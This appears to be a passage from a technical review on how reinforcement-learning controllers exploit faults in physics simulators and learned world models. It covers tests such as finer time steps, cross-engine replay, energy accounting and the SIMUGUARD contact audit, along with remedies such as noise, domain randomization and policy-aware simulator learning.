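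*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train walking controllers for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside neural simulators and then ran them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Every simulator that the author trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still in MuJoCo. The tests did not include a physical robot.

One possible reason is the way the learned simulator detects falls. A separate network predicts whether the robot has fallen, and the simulator counts a fall only when that network predicts one. The published recording used to train many of these simulators contains 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls. A network trained only on this recording would have no examples of falls and could easily classify an impossible posture as safe. This explanation is inferred from the data, and ordinary prediction error could also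 explain the failures, as with the incorrect motor models. The gap between the controller's scores in the learned simulator and in MuJoCo would show how much the errors had inflated its reward.

These two cases differ in almost everything besides the method. Of the studies here, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) comes closest to a direct test of derivatives, because it compares two optimizers within the same learned simulator. It uses neural-network models of several MuJoCo tasks to plan actions, once with derivatives of the model and once without. It then compares the reward the model predicted for each plan with the reward the plan earned in MuJoCo.

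On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, neither planner exploited the model's errors. On HalfCheetah, the planner with derivatives exploited them easily, and the planner without derivatives exploited them less strongly. The paper illustrates this with plots from a single moment in each task, so the comparison shows which planner exploited the errors more but doesn't reliably measure how often either one does.

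The number of actions in a plan could explain the pattern. A 30-step plan has 30 numbers to choose in Cartpole, which has one motor, and 180 in HalfCheetah, which has six. If a small change in the plan can increase the model's error, the derivative gives the best direction at once. A planner that tries 500 random changes of the same typical size and keeps the best would gain about 55 per cent as much as the derivative with 30 numbers, and about 23 per cent with 180.

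This calculation covers a single round of search. A planner without derivatives can repeat the process and catch up if it has enough time before the robot must act. This suggests that both planners can find the same errors, and that derivatives mainly make the search faster when there are many numbers to adjust. Derivatives would lose this advantage for an error that sets in abruptly.

### When the method stays the same

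In several experiments, researchers kept the main method and changed something else. Their results show how easily we could mistake the effects of noise, selection rules or the simulator for an effect of the method.

Milano and Nolfi tested the effect of noise by training the Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with evolution strategies and adding different amounts of noise to the actions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved the Hopper and the Humanoid and made no significant difference to Walker2d. Noise that started near 1.0, as in PPO, made all three perform worse. A comparison of evolution strategies with PPO that ignores this would attribute some effects of the noise to the algorithm.

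The cheetah experiment shows that selection can influence which exploits agents find. One of Zhang and colleagues' tuning methods, population-based training, trains several agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings. A second version could also return an agent to an earlier state when its performance dropped. When the team used this version to tune the planner's settings, the agents did not learn to cartwheel.

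They explain that an agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to cartwheel, and the second version replaced stumbling agents with better runners. This fits the results but may not be the full explanation, since most agents from a purely random search of settings also got ordinary running scores. Stored experience also mattered. Copied agents normally inherited the data the original had collected. Without that data, the best scores fell by 75 per cent when the team tuned how PETS trained its networks. A fall of that size would bring a score of 50,000 down to about 12,500, close to an ordinary fast run.

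The ANYmal D audit changed the simulator but kept the method of training controllers the same. The published simulator produced controllers that walked in MuJoCo. The audit trained 18 copies of it further on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed. Twenty additional training steps at the original learning rate were enough to turn a simulator that produced walking controllers into one that did not.

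The freedom given to the search also affected which exploits the agents found. The hide-and-seek agents never surfed on boxes in worlds without walls, and Batra and colleagues' humanoid could not have learned to slide on its hips under the original height limit.

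## Do noise and finer time steps remove the exploits?

Many of the cases so far remain uncertain because nobody reran the behaviour after removing the suspected error. Researchers can replay a behaviour with a smaller time step or in another physics engine, check its energy and momentum, or try it on hardware. Each test detects only some kinds of fault. The common remedies, a finer time step and added noise, also remove only some exploits.

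### Four tests of a suspected exploit

A smaller time step reveals errors that come from advancing in finite steps, and can show how much of the score depends on them. Suppose a gait reaches 2.0 m/s with a 4 ms step and 1.7 m/s with a 2 ms step. If the error shrinks with the square of the step, halving the step removes three quarters of it, so the full error is 0.4 m/s and the gait would reach 1.6 m/s without it. Contact errors rarely shrink this regularly, so it is worth the extra time to do a third run at 1 ms, which should give about 1.63 m/s if the assumption holds. A smaller step does not reveal faults in the model itself, such as a simulated motor that is too strong at high speed.

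Testing a behaviour in a second physics engine reveals faults in the first engine's collision detection or contact rule, but not faults that researchers copy across with the task, such as a flawed motor model. A behaviour can also fail in the second engine without having exploited a fault in the first, for example because the two engines model friction differently.

An energy account compares the energy $E$ of all the bodies, including energy stored in springs, with the work $W_t$ that motors and outside forces do in each step:

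$$E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t .$$

Friction and damping only lower the left side, so a violation means that the simulator created energy. A momentum account similarly checks that only outside forces change the velocity of the centre of mass. In the box-surfing case from hide-and-seek, the seeker's push looks like an ordinary outside force, so the sums balance unless someone also checks what the seeker is pushing against. Neither account detects excess motor torque, because the motor does the work in the simulation.

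Only a hardware test includes physics that nobody thought to model. But a failure on hardware doesn't by itself show what caused it, and many evolved creatures would be impractical to build.

The table applies the tests to four known faults. Only the can's energy gain and the comparison of engines for that fault are results. The other entries are inferences from the faults' causes.

| Fault | Smaller time step | Another engine | Energy or momentum | Hardware |
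|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Reveals it | Probably reveals it | Reveals it | Impractical |
| Box surfing | Misses it | Misses it if the push rule is copied | Reveals it if the push must have a source | Reveals it |
| Excess motor torque | Misses it | Misses it if the motor model is copied | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Can thrown from a basket | Probably misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |

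### Contact faults in current benchmarks

The can example in the last row comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose program SIMUGUARD (October 2026) checks robot benchmarks for contact faults. Before each physics step, it records the motor commands. After the step, it records the position and velocity of every body and the force and depth of every contact. It flags an object that suddenly speeds up after a contact, unless gravity or a push from the robot explains the motion.

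SIMUGUARD replays an episode by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded commands from the first step, which reproduces the recording bit for bit. Starting from a saved state partway through does not work, because PhysX cannot restore its contacts exactly and the motion drifts by millimetres to centimetres. With the full replay, SIMUGUARD can change one setting 0.1 s before the fault and keep everything before the change identical.

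When Zhou and colleagues changed a setting from the first step instead, some failures that involved no contact fault also became successes. A score that changes on replay is therefore weak evidence of an exploit unless ordinary behaviours keep their scores under the same change.

The 10 g can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one step, a gain of 2.4 joules, while no part of the robot touched it. The can would have to fall about 25 m to reach that speed. The fault made the policy fail, so it was not an exploit, but it shows that large contact faults persist in current benchmarks.

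| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes | With a contact fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 80 (3.9%) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | HyVLA | 220 | 10 (4.5%) |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) |

The faults are concentrated in a few tasks. On five RoboTwin tasks that use thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a fault. People need to check the detector's flags, since fewer than a third of those reviewed on RoboDojo and another benchmark, RoboLab, were real faults.

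The audit also found objects in RoboLab that stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. An optimizer rewarded for lifting could plausibly learn to exploit such a fault, but Zhou and colleagues studied only policies that were already trained.

### When finer computation does not help

Zhou and colleagues traced the can's ejection to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. When the engine computes the distance between two shapes, it discards triangles that it classifies as too thin. The threshold does not scale with the size of the object, so the engine also discards a usable right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm. The calculation then stops early and can report a deep overlap between pieces that are a median of 15 mm apart.

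A smaller time step would not correct that threshold and could make the ejection worse. Removing the median false overlap of 21.5 mm would take a speed of 5.4 m/s within 4 ms, but 10.8 m/s within 2 ms. This is an inference from how the engine removes overlap, because the team did not change the time step.

They did test a more thorough solver. They placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with real overlap, and let the engine push it out. Raising the number of solver iterations increased the median exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s, because the solver removed the overlap more completely within the step. MuJoCo threw the can from 5 per cent of the positions and PhysX from 91 per cent. With a shorter contact time constant, which makes contact stiffer, MuJoCo threw it from 42 per cent, so part of the difference between the engines comes from their settings.

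Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 1 m/s worked better. Applied just before the fault, the limit turned 18 of 21 failures in the can task into successes. But keeping it on for whole episodes cut LingBot-VA's success in another basket task from 90 to 50 per cent, so the limit also changed ordinary contact. Correcting the threshold removed the cause of the fault without this side effect. On the five container tasks, successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100 and episodes with a fault fell from 12 to none. The success rate on 39 other tasks barely changed.

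Correcting the threshold does not fix other faults. When a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, the two really did overlap, and the light cube shot away at 63 m/s with either threshold. In the same scene, no body exceeded 3.2 m/s in MuJoCo or in Rigid IPC, a simulator that prevents overlap.

### What noise removes

Noise removes an exploit when the behaviour needs precise timing and a miss scores lower than ordinary behaviour. Suppose an ordinary gait scores 1, and a trick scores 2 if a foot lands within a window 1 ms wide but 0.9 otherwise. With timing noise of 10 ms, the foot hits the window about 4 per cent of the time, so the trick averages 0.94, less than the ordinary gait. A friction error that adds 5 per cent at any timing still averages 1.05. In the bouncing-ball example, noise likewise hid the best starting heights but left an average gain in energy.

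An early experiment with evolution showed that noise can remove exploits but can also backfire. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The simulated sensors and motors had either no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times at each noise level for each of two tasks, then marked out of ten how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

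| Noise in simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave the marks themselves, based on subjective judgement, but individual controllers show what went wrong. One controller trained without noise learned to circle the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path. The controller also ignored the sensors on one side, so the robot hit obstacles.

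The wrong amount of simulated noise can create a new exploit. One controller evolved with doubled noise came to depend on that noise. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and when the robot faced the lamp, neither signal was strong enough to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

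### From noisy sensors to randomized physics

The 1995 experiment also tested whether extra noise could mask a simulator's unavoidable errors, but found only inconclusive support. Jakobi developed the idea in his 1997 paper, where he proposed sufficient conditions for evolved controllers to transfer to real robots.

Later work with policy gradients also randomized the physics, an approach known as domain randomization. The program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay, and the controller has to do well on average across the resulting simulators. A trick that needs one particular friction coefficient then loses its advantage, but box surfing would keep it because the reaction force is missing whatever the box weighs. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf in worlds with randomly generated walls and boxes.

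Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested randomized physics on two machines, one that tilts a plate to centre a ball and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Controllers trained with PPO in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Controllers trained across randomized simulators transferred in most cases.

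These failures do not show that the controllers exploited the simulator. Muratore and colleagues suggest an incorrect friction value as one explanation for the failures with the ball. Like the incorrect motor models, this error may not have helped the controller in simulation. All the controllers had more trouble transferring to the cart, possibly because the simulator did not model a worn plastic gear.

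### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues also define a measure of how much an optimizer benefits from the particular simulators it trains on. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of controller $\theta$ in a simulator with physical parameters $\xi$, and let training use $n$ randomly drawn simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)\right]-\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

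The first term is the best training score, averaged over possible draws of simulators. The second is the highest average score that a single controller can reach over the whole range. The bias is never negative, because the optimizer picks the controller that scores best on the simulators drawn.

For example, suppose friction is equally likely to be low or high. Controller A scores 12 with low friction and 8 with high friction, and controller B does the reverse, so both average 10. With one simulator, the optimizer always finds a controller that scores 12, so the bias is 2. With two simulators, the best average score is 12 when both have the same friction, which happens half the time, and 10 otherwise. The mean is therefore 11 and the bias is 1. With 100 simulators, the bias is about 0.16.

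A further controller, C, scores 15 at either friction level because every simulator has the same contact fault. With C included, the best training score is 15 for any draw, and so is the best average over the whole range. The bias is therefore zero, although C's score depends on an exploit. More random samples reduce the bias toward particular settings, but they don't reveal an error that all the simulators share.

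SPOTA, a training method from Muratore and colleagues, estimates how much a controller loses by training on a limited set of simulators. It compares the controller with others trained on different sets, and adds simulators until the estimated loss is small enough. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes the real machine lies within the randomized range, which nobody can guarantee.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves a guarantee for policies trained with domain randomization over a finite or sufficiently smooth class of simulators. Such a policy's average loss per step relative to the best policy for the real environment approaches zero as the task gets longer. The guarantee does not cover a real machine whose physics lies outside the class.

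Researchers can also adjust the range using a robot's real-world scores, as *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) does. This can move a friction range toward the right value, but it can't add a reaction force that the simulator leaves out.

### Training a simulator against its policies

Another approach is to search for exploits deliberately and repair the simulator each time one is found. Physicists did one round of this by hand when they corrected their carbon model after its atoms collapsed to one point. The next search found another error.

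Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, automate the process for learned simulators. They describe it as a game between two players:

$$\min_{\widehat M}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|.$$

Here $V_\pi(M)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the real environment $M$, with later rewards discounted, and $V_\pi(\widehat M)$ is the same total in the simulator $\widehat M$. One player looks for the policy whose two totals differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference.

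Low average prediction error is not enough, because a policy can return to the same error again and again. In the ANYmal D audit, for example, simulators that predicted motion better often still produced failing controllers. Dann and colleagues prove that

$$\max_\pi \big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\widehat M)\big| \le \gamma L\,V^*_{\text{err}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ limits how fast the predicted value can change with the state. $V^*_{\text{err}}$ is the largest discounted total of one-step prediction errors that any policy can collect in the real environment. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1$, an error of at most 0.001 per step limits the difference to 0.099. If a policy can stay where the error is 0.1, the limit rises to 9.9, even if the simulator is almost perfect everywhere else.

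Finding such a policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which prediction error is the reward. The algorithm trains a policy to seek out errors, collects real data where that policy goes, retrains the simulator and repeats. The guarantee for the practical version holds only if the data cover every state that an exploiting policy would visit. An idealized form of the game also provably converges, provided both players learn well enough over many rounds.

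In tests on five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The method had an advantage in this comparison because it could collect more data, while the standard model trained only on initial data that under-represented those regions.

In a second experiment, the team gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies from the new method's simulators came close to the best possible score in the real environment on all four tasks, while those from the standard simulators failed on three. The "real" environments were simulations, so the results do not show that the method removes errors relative to actual physics. The methods differed in both how they collected data and how they trained the simulator, and the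 experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Do the remedies work for all three methods?

A smaller time step reduces the same integration error for every optimizer, but the side effects differ. For evolution, the main one is slower rollouts. A policy gradient also has to learn from a larger number of noisy actions if the controller acts at every step. Differentiable physics has to compute gradients through a longer chain of calculations, and the gradient at an elastic bounce can still have the wrong sign however short the step is.

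The effect of noise depends even more on the method. Policy gradients already average over noisy actions. Evolution has to test each candidate often enough to tell a reliable controller from a lucky one, and Jakobi and colleagues used only two trials per evaluation. In differentiable physics, averaged derivatives can leave out how much worse the result is for samples that miss, as with the ball that missed the pivoting bar. Noise could therefore lower a fragile exploit's average score without steering an optimizer that uses those derivatives away from it. This follows from how the derivatives are estimated, but the noise experiments described here did not test it.

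Randomized physics can also work with trajectory optimization, not only with policy gradients. Muratore and colleagues cite a 2015 method that planned motions across a set of different models and transferred them to physical humanoids. This doesn't show that randomization removes the same exploits in trajectory optimization as it does under PPO.

In theory, policy-aware learning covers every policy, but in practice it can only correct errors that its search finds. Dann and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic in their main control experiments, and a simulator repaired against that method could still contain faults that evolution or differentiable physics would find more easily.

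None of these experiments tested the same remedy on all three methods in a simulator with a known fault. The two versions of PhysX that Zhou and colleagues compared would be a useful starting point because they differ in a single constant. Researchers could reward policies for throwing the can as far as possible and train them in both versions with evolution and with policy gradients. Testing differentiable physics would also require derivatives that match each version's contact calculation.
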